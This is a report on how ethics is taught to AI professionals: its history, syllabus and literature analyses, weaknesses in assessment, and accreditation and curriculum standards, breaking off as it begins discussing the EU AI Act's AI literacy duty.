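# Ethics education for AI professionals: how it is taught, whether it changes decisions, and what an integrated curriculum would need

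## What ethics education for AI professionals is and what it is meant to change

Ethics education for AI professionals teaches people who work on artificial intelligence to notice, judge and act on moral issues in their work. It includes university courses, short sessions inside technical classes, certificates, training at work and programmes on the safety of advanced AI. Topics include personal data, biased predictions, legal duties and the danger that a system will behave in ways its developers did not intend.

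In this report, an AI professional is anyone whose job includes building, testing, buying, auditing or regulating AI systems. This includes software developers, but also a hospital manager who chooses between two diagnostic products and the official who later inspects the product. Universities mostly reach one part of this group. *AI ethics education* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 publications on university teaching and found that it was concentrated in computing and engineering, with undergraduates as the main audience.

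### The decisions at stake

Three decisions that come up in ordinary AI work show what ethics education is for. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018) includes guidance for members on each.

The first decision is which data to use. Suppose a team is building a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent, and a charity offers its records from giving debt advice. The records would probably improve the predictions. Under the ACM code, though, computing professionals should not use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent, and they should take special care when merging collections. The team therefore has to consider whether the records improve accuracy and whether the tenants agreed to this use at the same time, and often one person has to answer both questions.

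Someone also has to decide whether to release a model, sometimes when it has passed every planned test but nobody has had time to try it in a setting where customers are likely to use it. ACM asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems, and for frequent reassessment when future risks can't be predicted reliably, but it gives no threshold for release. The people in charge must still weigh what users gain from an early release against possible harm to people who never chose to use the product.

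Professionals must also decide whether to report a problem. ACM members have a duty to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. ACM also warns that misguided reporting can do harm, so a professional should assess the situation first. It leaves the individual to decide how much evidence is enough, whom to tell, and what to do after a second refusal. ACM therefore counts skill in "recognizing and navigating ethical challenges" as part of professional competence, alongside technical knowledge.

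### The forms of teaching

A standalone course is a whole course on ethics, separate from the technical courses. A department of computing, philosophy, media studies or law may run it.

An embedded module places one or a few ethics sessions inside a technical course. Students in a machine learning class, for example, discuss discrimination in hiring while learning the algorithms. Grosz and colleagues (2019), in *Embedded EthiCS*, describe such a programme at Harvard. They started it partly because they had seen students who cared about ethics lose sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical design task.

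A professional certificate is a credential that a professional body, university or company issues to people who complete a course or pass an examination. Many candidates already have jobs. The subject is often AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and internal procedures that control how organisations build and use AI.

Employer training is whatever an organisation provides for its own staff, from a yearly online module on company policy to a workshop for a team with a live project. Unlike a university, an employer also controls the deadlines, promotions and reporting channels that staff face after the training.

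AI safety programmes prepare people to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from misuse and from systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Some are reading courses of a few weeks, and others are mentored research fellowships. Many operate outside university degrees, and their organisers may not use the word "ethics". This report includes them because they address some of the same decisions as ethics education, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, which is both a moral and a technical question.

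### From codes of conduct to tech ethics courses

*A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) traces the field to Norbert Wiener, an MIT professor who worked on automatic anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and concluded that such machines would remake society. Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950, but few people followed it up until the mid-1960s, when computer crime and government databases became public worries.

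ACM issued guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and a full code in 1972. The 1972 date comes from ACM's archive; Bynum and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* both date the code's adoption to 1973. Donn Parker, who wrote about computer crime, led the drafting.

University teaching came a little later. Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics in 1976 when he noticed that cases often raised new moral considerations once a computer was involved. He called the field "computer ethics", developed a course and published a starter kit for other teachers in 1978. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor gave the field its best-known description. He argued that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, and that there is often no policy for those choices or an inadequate one. He called this a "policy vacuum". Deborah Johnson's textbook, published the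 same year, set the pattern for university courses for nearly a decade.

Johnson held that computers raise familiar problems, such as privacy, ownership and responsibility, in new forms, while Maner thought that some of the problems were wholly new. Their disagreement affects what students should be taught. If Johnson is right, students mostly need ordinary moral concepts and practice in applying them. On Maner's view, they may need considerable technical knowledge before they can recognize the problem, which makes it harder to leave the teaching to a philosophy department alone.

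By the 1990s there was also institutional pressure to teach ethics. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), Maner observed that accreditation boards had begun to require more ethics in computing degrees, and he suspected that they thought future professionals needed remedial moral education. ACM's 1992 code advised members to settle conflicts by thinking about its general principles rather than looking up detailed regulations, which only works for people who have had some practice. The code also became dated, and when ACM's ethics committee began revising it, the committee noted in *Communications of the ACM* that accountable algorithms had been inconceivable to many members in 1992.

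The most recent wave of courses dates from about 2017. Late that year, Cathy O'Neil wrote in a *New York Times* opinion piece that academics were "asleep at the wheel" on technology ethics. Her article cannot have started the whole wave, since Harvard's embedded modules began that spring. *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the controversy over the article led to a public spreadsheet, associated with the researcher Casey Fiesler, in which people listed the courses they knew of. By January 2021 it held 259 courses. That count doesn't measure growth, because it depends on who added courses, but it does show that many courses existed by 2021.

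### Rest's four components

Whether an ethics course does any good depends on what acting well requires. In the early 1980s, the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components, and researchers on professional ethics still use his model. Sensitivity is noticing that a situation has a moral side and seeing whom one's actions could affect. Judgment, also called moral reasoning, is working out which action is right. Motivation is giving that action priority over other things one wants. Character is the persistence and practical skill to carry it out.

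Each component can fail in its own way. Bebeau, who worked with Rest and taught ethics to dental students for decades, describes these failures in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008). People miss the problem, build elaborate arguments to justify what they are doing, put personal concerns ahead of moral ones, or lose their resolve and act ineffectively.

Suppose an engineer is running the final tests on software her company sells for ranking emergency patients by urgency, nine days before release. The overall error rate is within the contract's limit, but one table shows that the model underrates urgency more often for patients who arrived with an interpreter.

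She may never open that table, because the contract mentions only the overall rate. Or she may open it and see a statistical oddity in a small group, without realising that these people will wait too long for a doctor. Teaching can improve her sensitivity by making it routine to break results down by group and ask whom the errors affect. It can also fail here, because an engineer who learned about bias from a case on facial recognition might not recognise it in a triage score.

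If she does see the problem, she has to judge what to do about it. The company could delay, release with a warning, exclude these patients from the ranking, or release now and fix the model later. The right choice depends on facts such as how many patients the error affects and how well nurses rank the same patients without software. "Nurses make this mistake too" might be a good reason to release or just an excuse, and she cannot tell which until somebody finds out how often nurses make it. A course can train her to ask for that comparison, but it can also make her better at defending whatever she was already inclined to do.

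Suppose an AI professional concludes that a release should wait. Her colleagues have worked weekends on it, and the manager who wants to ship it decides whether she gets promoted. Bebeau would start teaching with the motivation to act in such situations. Students should learn what their profession expects of them and ask whether they accept it as part of who they are. Bebeau's evidence comes from dentistry, where practitioners answer to a licensing board. Most AI engineers have no such board, so a teacher has less of a shared professional role to point to.

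Finally, she must write up the finding so that its importance is clear, send it to someone with the power to act, and persist after somebody promises to look at it in the next version. Pappas and Berne (2026), in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, argue that engineering programmes neglect this step. In their view, junior engineers usually know what they ought to say but not how to say it without endangering themselves, so Pappas and Berne have students script and rehearse such conversations. Rehearsal will not help much if the company has no channel for her report or if her manager overrules her.

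The engineer went through the four components in order, but Bebeau stresses that they interact and that a person can start with any of them. The engineer could instead have withheld her signature because she felt uneasy, and only afterwards worked out what was bothering her.

There is some evidence that the components are separate. Bebeau reports a dissertation in which Di You compared 120 dental students' scores on tests of all four and found correlations from .004 to .26. Even at .26, one score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in another. But imprecise tests also produce low correlations, so the abilities may be more closely related than the scores are.

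A second set of results comes from 41 dental practitioners whom a licensing board had sent for ethics instruction after disciplinary action. Bebeau found that 38 of them fell short on at least one component. The eight who had provided specialist care below the specialists' standard all had acceptable scores for sensitivity but low scores for judgment. In some cases of insurance fraud, the dentist had manipulated the system to get a patient needed care, out of an excessive sense of responsibility. The figure of 38 means less if many dentists with clean records would also fall short on at least one test. The individual cases are more instructive because they suggest that the same kind of misconduct can call for quite different remedies.

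### Four levels of outcome

Rest's components describe what goes on in a person, but an evaluator sees only the evidence the person gives. It helps to sort that evidence into four levels.

| Level | What the person does | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Notices that a situation raises an ethical issue | Issues spotted in a case or design | Whether the person can work out what to do |
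| Reasoning | Works out and justifies what ought to be done | Essays, scored dilemmas | Whether the person would choose to do it |
| Stated intention | Says what he or she would do | Answers to vignettes (short invented situations), surveys | Whether the person does it when it is costly |
| Conduct | Acts, in a real setting | Workplace records, observation | Why the person did it |

A survey in which students report feeling more aware of ethics is weaker than any of these, because a student can sincerely report this and still miss the next ethical problem.

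Success at one level does not establish success at the next, because each level requires something more. The eight dentists could notice an ethical issue and still reason poorly about it. Good reasoning does not guarantee good conduct either. Pappas and Berne cite reviews in which measures of moral judgment explained roughly 10 to 15% of the variance in observed moral behaviour, equivalent to a correlation of between about .3 and .4. Reasoning matters, but most of the variation has other sources, including the setting. Bebeau quotes research, collected for the US Institute of Medicine, which concluded that moral action comes from the interaction between a person's competence and "the moral features of the situation".

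Stated intention may be closer to conduct than reasoning is, but students risk nothing by answering a vignette, and by the end of a course they have a fair idea of which answer the teacher hopes for. Pappas and Berne surveyed 84 engineering students before and after their own course, and the students' stated intention to speak up rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. They describe this as a sign of what teaching can shift in a classroom, not as evidence of behaviour at work.

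Good conduct does not prove good reasoning. Bebeau points out that a professional can follow a norm without having thought about it. Our engineer might report the triage error only because the company's release form has a box for error rates by patient group. The patients would be just as well off. This is a reason to compare ethics teaching with changes to forms and procedures, as well as with no teaching.

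Evidence is scarcest on behaviour, the outcome that matters most to people outside the classroom. Bebeau found in *The defining issues test and the four component model* (2002) that most studies of ethics in professional education had measured only moral judgment. Hillis and colleagues report that evaluators of AI ethics courses have relied mainly on self-report and reflection and have rarely assessed behaviour. ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States, requires graduates to be able to recognise ethical responsibilities and make informed judgments, but a programme can meet that standard without finding out what its graduates go on to do.

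This leaves two questions to test. The first is whether the teaching is fragmented, with each discipline covering its own part of AI ethics and few students studying the others. Javed and colleagues think it is, and describe the division as Build, Assess and Govern. Course documents can show what each department teaches, but finding out what any one student has studied requires enrolment records. The second question is whether the teaching changes decisions. Answering it calls for evidence of conduct, preferably from comparing people who had the teaching with similar people who did not, since those who choose an ethics course may already differ from their colleagues. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a well-integrated curriculum might not change decisions at work, and a single module in an otherwise fragmented degree might change an important one.

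## What course syllabuses and published course descriptions show

The claim that AI ethics teaching is fragmented rests largely on one analysis of syllabuses. Javed and colleagues used software to sort the vocabulary of 166 syllabuses into topics. They concluded that students learn AI ethics separately by discipline, with computing, humanities and law departments each covering their own part. Their data support the weaker conclusion that departments differ in emphasis, since computing departments, taken together, divide their ethics courses almost evenly among the topics. The difference is sharper between courses devoted to AI ethics, which cover many topics, and technical AI courses. At leading US universities, most technical AI courses don't mention ethics in the syllabus.

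### Sorting 166 syllabuses into topics

Javed and colleagues started from the public spreadsheet of technology ethics courses that grew up after 2017. They removed entries without a public syllabus, syllabuses in languages other than English, and any that did not mention AI, machine learning, deep learning or data science. That left 123 of the 259 entries. To find courses in neglected regions they ran web searches through connections in countries such as India, Turkey and South Africa, and added another 43. The result is still heavily North American, with 116 courses from there, 33 from Europe, 11 from Asia and six from Oceania and South America. (The paper's abstract gives higher numbers for Europe and the smaller regions, but those add up to 173 courses.)

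They then used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and a syllabus as a mixture of topics. In the usual version, the software first assigns every word in every syllabus to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly and reassigns each one, favouring topics that already contain many copies of that word and already account for much of that syllabus. After many passes, words such as "philosophy", "moral" and "robot" collect in one topic because the same syllabuses use them.

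This method is crude because the software ignores word order, so a statement that a course will leave out privacy law counts the same as a statement that it will cover it. The researchers also have to choose the number of topics. Javed and colleagues chose ten, with the help of a score for how well each topic's most probable words go together. Five of the ten were about running a course, such as grades, plagiarism and participation. The researchers set these aside and rescaled the rest. Two experts in AI ethics and teaching then named the other five after looking at the most probable words in each and the syllabuses where it was common.

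Media and society covers platforms, the internet, culture and public life. Philosophy covers moral theory, robots and the future. Responsibility is about designing systems that take account of the people they affect, and Data security combines data management with law and bias. The fifth topic, Applications, covers technical development and projects, but its leading words also include "video", "story" and "table", so it may be partly a mix of words that didn't fit the other topics. No topic is called ethics because the method picks out words that distinguish one syllabus from another, and nearly all of these syllabuses use the word "ethics".

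The names the experts chose for the topics affect how the results read. The leading words for Responsibility include "principle", "build", "user" and "law", and the topic's vocabulary is closest to that of Data security. If the experts had named it "Accountability and law", the same numbers would have made computing departments look considerably more like law departments.

### The Build, Assess, Govern model

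Javed and colleagues sorted the courses by the department that taught them. Computing or engineering departments taught 71, humanities departments (including media studies and communication) taught 62, and law or policy departments taught five. Two or more departments taught the other 28 together.

The team also used Bloom's taxonomy to assess what teachers expected students to be able to do. The taxonomy ranks learning aims from remembering and understanding, through applying and analysing, to evaluating and creating. Each level has a published list of verbs, and the team counted how often those verbs appeared. A 250-word syllabus with five verbs from the evaluating list would score 0.02 for evaluation.

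Javed and colleagues analysed topics, departments and verbs together and found three clusters. In Build, computing departments teach Responsibility and Applications, and the aims are applying and creating. In Assess, multidisciplinary courses cover Philosophy and Applications, and the aims are analysing and evaluating. In Govern, humanities and law departments teach Data security and Media and society, and the aims are remembering and understanding. Javed and colleagues conclude that engineers learn to design systems but gain little insight into whether those systems are lawful or socially desirable, while lawyers learn to apply rules but get little practice in weighing risks against benefits.

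Several of these connections were judgment calls. No topic had analysing as its main aim, so the team attached analysing to evaluating. They placed Applications in two clusters and chose the three cluster names based on the kind of professional work each cluster resembled.

The verb counts are the weakest part. "Explain" is on the lists for four of the six levels. The counts also partly reflect which department wrote the syllabus, because "read" and "write" count as remembering, while "code", "debug" and "program" count as creating. A philosophy teacher who asks students to read a chapter and write an essay about it is credited with memorisation, and a computing teacher who asks them to program a classifier is credited with creativity.

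Even so, the differences are modest. Computing accounted for 32% of creating verbs and humanities for 29% of remembering verbs, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups of departments used them equally often. Javed and colleagues also found that stated aims often did not match teaching methods. Computing syllabuses listed creating and applying as aims, but they also made the most use of methods that the team associated with remembering, such as lectures and tests. Computing students may therefore spend much of the course listening, even when the stated aim is to "build".

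### How much the departments differ

The topic shares are better evidence than the verbs. To check how evenly each group of departments divided its teaching among the five topics, we squared the group's five shares and added the squares. An equal division would score 0.20, and teaching only one topic would score 1. Javed and colleagues did not calculate this score, so we calculated it from their published shares and put it in the last column of the table.

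| Department | Courses | Media and society | Philosophy | Responsibility | Data security | Applications | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 71 | 16% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 21% | 0.20 |
| Multidisciplinary | 28 | 17% | 31% | 14% | 15% | 22% | 0.22 |
| Humanities | 62 | 31% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% | 0.22 |
| Law | 5 | 8.5% | 17% | 15% | 45% | 15% | 0.28 |

Computing courses spread their coverage almost evenly across topics. Humanities and multidisciplinary courses each have one leading topic, at 31%, and cover the rest fairly evenly. Only law looks specialised, but that result depends on five syllabuses, all from North America, so one or two unusual courses could have produced it. There are certainly more than five law courses on AI worldwide. Javed and colleagues suspect that law teachers seldom put AI terms in their course titles and may not think of adding their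 courses to a list about technology ethics.

Computing courses gave 21% of their content to the topic that contains most of the legal vocabulary, compared with 13% in humanities courses. This is evidence against the worry that engineers know nothing of the law. Responsibility, the largest topic in computing courses, is also the topic whose leading words appear most often in ACM's code of ethics.

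Region also complicates the comparison, because 52 of the 62 humanities courses were North American, and North American courses as a whole favoured Media and society. The data can't show how much of this preference comes from humanities departments and how much from American and Canadian universities in general.

The shares in our calculation are averages over many courses, so they can hide how narrow individual courses are, a limitation that works in favour of Javed and colleagues. If a computing department ran five ethics courses, each on a different topic, its average would be perfectly even although a student who took one course would learn about only one topic. Javed and colleagues provide some evidence about individual courses by grouping the syllabuses by their largest topic. That topic took up between 24% and 34% of the text, each of the other four took up between 6% and 10%, and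 administrative matter filled the remainder. Without the administrative part, the largest topic accounts for roughly 41% to 51% of a typical syllabus, again by our calculation. Some of this is unavoidable, since every mixture has a largest part, but about half is a lot when an even split among five topics would give each 20%.

So individual courses are considerably more specialised than departments. Someone who takes a single ethics course will probably spend about half of it on one topic, and the department running the course gives only a rough idea of which topic that will be. Syllabuses in which Philosophy was the largest topic gave 10% of their text to Applications, while those in which Applications was the largest gave only about 6% each to Philosophy and Responsibility.

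### Ethics courses compared with technical courses

All 166 courses were about AI ethics in some way. Most engineers spend most of their time in other courses, and a student who never chooses an ethics course will meet the subject only if a technical teacher covers it. Hand-coded studies offer some evidence on whether technical teachers do.

In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analysed 115 syllabuses, mainly from US courses, taken from the same spreadsheet that Javed and colleagues later used. They coded the syllabuses by hand and identified 15 topics, including philosophy, professional ethics, and civic responsibility and misinformation. They also found two main kinds of learning aim: recognising ethical issues, and applying rules or creating solutions. Javed and colleagues counted verbs instead and found all six Bloom levels used about equally.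 The hand-coded result is probably closer to what the teachers meant, because a reader can tell whether "explain" refers to an exercise in criticism or a definition in an exam.

In *More Than “If Time Allows”*, the same three researchers (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) then compared 31 standalone AI ethics courses from 22 US universities with 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics. Two of the researchers read schedules, reading lists and course descriptions, agreed on a set of categories, and recorded which ones each course covered.

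The standalone courses covered a broad range of topics. Bias appeared in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. Philosophy or morality and the effects of algorithms on society, such as filter bubbles and targeted propaganda, each appeared in 45%. Privacy was an explicit topic in 32%. Only two of the 31 courses mentioned traditional theories such as utilitarianism. Teachers relied instead on recent cases, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and on news articles, many of them about Facebook.

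The percentages are less precise than they look. Garrett and colleagues point out that a class on facial recognition might be classified under privacy, bias or law, depending on how the teacher described it. Still, more than half of the standalone courses covered law and policy, which would be surprising if only law departments taught law.

The technical courses covered far fewer topics, mostly bias, fairness and privacy. Garrett and colleagues think teachers may often have treated these as mathematical problems. Three courses, for instance, taught differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. A student can master this technique without asking whether anyone should have collected the data. Most of the technical courses left ethics until the last two classes.

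The technical courses that Garrett and colleagues studied were exceptions. They came from an earlier survey by Saltz and others of AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 highly ranked US computing programmes. Even on a generous count, only 12% of the technical courses in that survey mentioned anything related to ethics in a syllabus or description. Some teachers may have raised the subject without listing it, but if the figure is even roughly right, an engineer who takes only technical courses gets little of Build, Assess or Govern.

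This fragmentation differs from the kind Javed and colleagues describe. A balanced ethics course in a computing department can still reach few of the students who will later build models, especially if it is optional.

### What published papers add

Some teachers describe the ethics teaching in their technical courses in journal articles and conference papers. Hillis and colleagues searched for such papers up to mid-2024 and found 50,766 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team screened 9,441 before stopping because relevant papers had become rare. They ended up with 43 papers.

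Of these, 23 described ethics teaching embedded in technical courses and 11 described standalone teaching. These counts don't show how common each type is in universities, because a teacher who tries something new in a machine learning class has more reason to write a paper about it than one who has taught computer ethics for 15 years. The 12% figure from leading US programmes suggests that embedded teaching was still rare, at least at the time of the survey.

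Of the 43 papers, 31 covered the fundamentals of ethics and 27 covered bias and fairness. Fewer covered social impact (18), privacy (15), transparency and explainability (10), governance and regulation (9), or trust and human oversight (2). Hillis and colleagues suggest that bias gets so much attention partly because good cases and teaching materials are easy to find.

They list the papers behind each number, so we can check whether the gap between bias and governance depends on the format, using our own counts below.

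| Format | Papers | Cover bias and fairness | Cover governance and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded in a technical course | 23 | 15 | 3 |
| Standalone | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Two papers appear in both rows because they describe both formats. The numbers are small, but they match the pattern in the US syllabuses. Technical courses that include ethics usually cover bias and mostly leave out law and regulation. A plausible practical reason is that a teacher can fit an exercise on unequal error rates into a lesson on classifiers, whereas a lesson on who must approve a system, and what happens when it fails an inspection, has no obvious place in the usual sequence of algorithms.

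Counting each paper once, only seven of the 43 covered students from outside computing and engineering, and five of those seven also covered computing students. The count does not show whether the two groups were taught together. Seven is very few for a subject that future managers, inspectors and lawyers also need, but it probably understates what law and business schools teach, because Hillis and colleagues excluded papers in which AI ethics education was only a small part. A law professor who spends two weeks of a technology law course on automated decisions might never call this AI ethics education.

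Wiese, Patil and colleagues (2025) published a narrower review, also called *AI ethics education*. They looked for papers with empirical data on teaching between 2018 and January 2023, in schools as well as universities, and found 25. Nine described workshops, summer camps and other activities outside the normal curriculum, most of them for schoolchildren. Five described standalone courses, and four described teaching within another course. The other seven included syllabus reviews and interviews with teachers.

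None of the 25 described ethics teaching that ran through a whole curriculum, although specialists have recommended this for years. Wiese and colleagues also found no teaching for AI experts, business leaders, policymakers or the general workforce. The first gap is the bigger problem for anyone arguing for an integrated curriculum, because the early literature offers no example to evaluate.

The two reviews differ on which teaching methods are most common. Hillis and colleagues found lectures in 23 papers, case studies in 18, practical projects in 12 and role play in six. Wiese and colleagues found that practical activities were the most common method, followed by discussion. In one middle-school exercise, pupils wrote algorithms for the best peanut butter and jelly sandwich and then considered how a doctor, a parent and a classmate would each define "best". The difference arises partly because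 Wiese and colleagues included schoolchildren, who are less likely to be taught through lectures. Wiese and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to publish their novel methods, so ordinary university teaching may well involve more lecturing than either review suggests.

Comparisons of this kind also depend on what counts as ethics. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers on ethics teaching in university computing courses and found that most did not define ethics. The definitions in the rest ranged from moral theory to specific problems such as hacking, so two courses that both include ethics can have almost no content in common.

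### How teachers assessed learning

Published course descriptions sometimes report how teachers assessed what students had learned, which syllabuses rarely do in any detail. In the 43 papers that Hillis and colleagues reviewed, teachers usually asked the students. Fifteen papers used a survey or questionnaire, six used assignments or exams, and three used interviews. Few used a validated test of moral reasoning, one that researchers have checked against other evidence of the same ability. When teachers did use grades, the papers often did not separate the marks for ethics from other marks.

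Many papers claimed results without measuring them. Greater ethical awareness was the most common learning outcome, claimed in 28 papers. By our count, 12 of those 28 used no survey, graded work or interviews. Four of the 12 had students write reflections, and a few are reviews of other people's work, but some only stated what students would gain. Hillis and colleagues cite a course description stating that students will understand the capabilities and limits of AI systems, with no evidence that any student did. They also found almost no reports of neutral or negative results, so disappointing courses probably go unpublished.

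No paper followed students over time. Hillis and colleagues also found no direct comparison of embedded and standalone teaching in AI ethics. The closest was a study of postgraduate business students, who rated the two formats as about equally effective. The 23 papers on embedded teaching therefore show that many teachers find it workable, but not whether their students learn more from it.

Wiese and colleagues found a somewhat better record, as expected, since they included only papers with data. Of the 25 papers they reviewed, ten combined qualitative and quantitative assessment, six used only qualitative methods, four used only quantitative methods, and five described no assessment.

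Wiese and colleagues mainly criticize teachers for often measuring the course for the sake of a publication while giving students little feedback on their own work. In one study, pupils wrote stories about AI over three months, and their scores on an AI literacy test rose. Wiese and colleagues note that three months of lessons on the subject should produce some improvement anyway, so the higher scores are little evidence that writing stories helped. Another teacher reported that students' projects had applied ethical principles to an AI system. Wiese and colleagues respond that students can apply a principle well or badly, and need to be told which they did.

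That criticism matters especially for professional training. The engineer with the triage software could report on a questionnaire that she feels confident about fairness, and her project grade could reflect that she mentioned it, but neither would show whether she can tell a serious disparity from a trivial one. Hillis and colleagues recommend at least one task in which students identify the ethical issues in a realistic scenario, weigh the competing values, justify a recommendation and admit what they are unsure of, with a teacher grading the result against explicit criteria. Such performance-based assessment was uncommon in the papers they reviewed.

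### Scoring syllabuses for justice

Most of the syllabuses discussed so far are from 2021 or earlier. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 more recent US syllabuses on fairness and ethics in AI and related areas. Sixteen were from computer science departments and the rest from fields such as law, public policy and biostatistics. Eighteen of the 24 were for graduate students.

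The team wrote 20 criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, to assess whether the courses dealt with justice. They took justice to mean giving people what they need in view of the particular barriers they face, and helping to remove those barriers. Some criteria concern content, such as whether a course discusses the harm a system can do. Others concern teaching, such as whether students can show what they know in several ways. A few are only distantly related to justice, such as whether the syllabus follows the university's template.

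Andrews and colleagues used four prompts to have GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, rate each syllabus as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. Agreement between the four sets of ratings was weak to moderate. The model gave relatively high scores as an instructor and lower ones as a department chair, especially for the accessibility of course materials.

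Andrews and colleagues suggest that justice-oriented elements may be more visible to people who teach than to administrators, but one model's answers to four prompts are weak evidence for this. The scores measure how GPT-4o-mini responds to the words "department chair", and a real chair might disagree with a real instructor about different things. The model also had trouble counting and once reported more syllabuses than the team had given it, so the team checked its counts by hand. A current model would probably count the 24 syllabuses correctly, but it still could not stand in for four people with different jobs unless somebody had compared its ratings with theirs.

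Fairness, ethics and social impact were the most common themes, and justice was among the least common. Where justice came up, it mostly meant legal accountability. The courses had little reading in common. The most popular main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in four of the 24 courses, and the next, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, in three. Graduates of two courses with nearly the same title may have read none of the same books, and departmental averages would not show this fragmentation.

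### The limits of course documents

The studies by Fiesler and colleagues, Garrett and colleagues, and Javed and colleagues all drew on the same spreadsheet, to which teachers had added their own courses, so they should not be counted as three separate confirmations. Garrett and colleagues note that this favours people who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. Such people may well put more effort into their ethics teaching than others. If so, the typical course is narrower than the studies suggest.

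The restriction to English leaves out most of the world's universities. Even in English-speaking countries, many syllabuses are behind a login on a university's learning platform. Javed and colleagues found only 11 courses in Asia, which trains a large share of the world's AI engineers, so their statement that Asian courses are well balanced across topics should carry very little weight.

Course documents also go out of date. Javed and colleagues finished collecting theirs in January 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, and Garrett and colleagues used older material. Many teachers have surely rewritten their courses since then. The 24 syllabuses from 2025 are too few and too different in kind to measure the change.

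The main limitation of this evidence is that a syllabus is only a plan. One line reading "privacy" may stand for ten minutes of teaching or three weeks, and a teacher may discuss fairness all term without listing it. Only a minority of the technical courses include ethics, and most of those schedule it for the end of term, when plans are especially unreliable. One listed ethics as a discussion topic "if time allows", so it is counted as including ethics even though its students may never have had the discussion.

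## Why the teaching stays divided

Accreditors and professional bodies expect computing students to learn some ethics but leave each department to decide who teaches it and how. Within universities, the obstacles to joint teaching are mostly practical: crowded degrees, a shortage of qualified teachers, temporary funding and slow course approval. The evidence for these obstacles comes mainly from interviews and teachers' accounts, which are better for identifying obstacles than for measuring how much each one matters. Some of the division is reasonable, since hardly anyone can be an expert in machine learning, discrimination law and moral philosophy at once.

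### What computing degrees should include

ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence jointly recommend what a computer science degree should contain. The latest edition of their recommendations, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), usually called CS2023, divides the subject into 17 areas, one of which is Society, Ethics, and the Profession. It sets core hours for what every graduate must know and further hours for programmes that study an area in depth.

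| Topic in Society, Ethics, and the Profession | Core hours | Further hours |
|---|---|---|
| Social context | 3 | 2 |
| Methods for ethical analysis | 2 | 1 |
| Professional ethics | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy and civil liberties | 2 | 1 |
| Computer crime, security policy and the law | 2 | 1 |
| Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | 2 | 2 |
| Communication | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 1 |
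| Sustainability | 1 | 1 |
| History | 1 | 1 |
| Economies of computing | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

The CS2023 task force describes the 32 hours for this area as a doubling of the 16 in the 2013 edition. But only 18 of the 32 are required for every student, including two hours on communication and one on history. ACM puts the core of the whole curriculum at 270 hours, so this area gets just under 7%. Its 18 core hours are more than the 12 for artificial intelligence and far fewer than the 55 for mathematics, according to the curriculum's *Body of Knowledge*. A typical course has about 45 lecture hours, so all 18 would fill less than half of one.

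Individual topics get very little time. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, an undated list of core ethics topics, includes seven topics under professional ethics, one of which is how to report systems or conduct that may break the law or a professional code. If the two hours for professional ethics were divided equally, reporting would get about 17 minutes. Teachers can return to it in other courses, and the task force hopes they will.

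The task force argues strongly against confining ethics to a separate course, because students may conclude that technical work has no ethical side. It wants ethics taught from the first year and wherever it naturally arises, such as in a database class when students learn to combine data sets. A programme with only a dedicated ethics course would go "explicitly against the spirit of these recommendations", unless it had a strong practical reason. But departments can ignore the recommendations.

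Accreditation has more force. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to be able to "recognize professional responsibilities" and to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". Programmes must also cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET specifies these topics but lets each department choose the courses. Its general criteria require teachers to be competent in the programme's discipline and able to cover the curriculum between them, but don't specifically require anyone trained in ethics or law.

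A department can therefore meet the standard with a full course, a few modules or a project, provided it can document that students reach the outcome. This flexibility may help explain why practice varies so much. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (2025), a review of 250 computer science degrees worldwide, found that only 33% required an ethics course and that almost half of the universities offered no course in computing ethics. Some of those universities may teach ethics inside technical courses, and ABET has less influence over the many that are outside the United States.

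Other professions set their own ethical expectations, usually about their members' conduct. *Mapping Ethics Integration Across Engineering Curricula* (Wiley, 2026) notes that business schools typically follow the standards of their accreditor, AACSB, and often present ethics as corporate responsibility and professional conduct. Social work and education programmes tie ethics to their own professional codes. Law students learn what lawyers owe their clients, and medical students learn about consent and confidentiality. Each approach is sensible for its own profession, but a hospital's lawyer, doctors and purchasing manager could all have studied ethics without learning what to ask about a diagnostic model's errors.

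### The AI literacy duty in EU law

European law applies to some of these people later, at work. Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers organisations of any size and in any sector that develop AI systems ("providers") or use them ("deployers"). It extends to their employees and to contractors who operate or use AI on their behalf.

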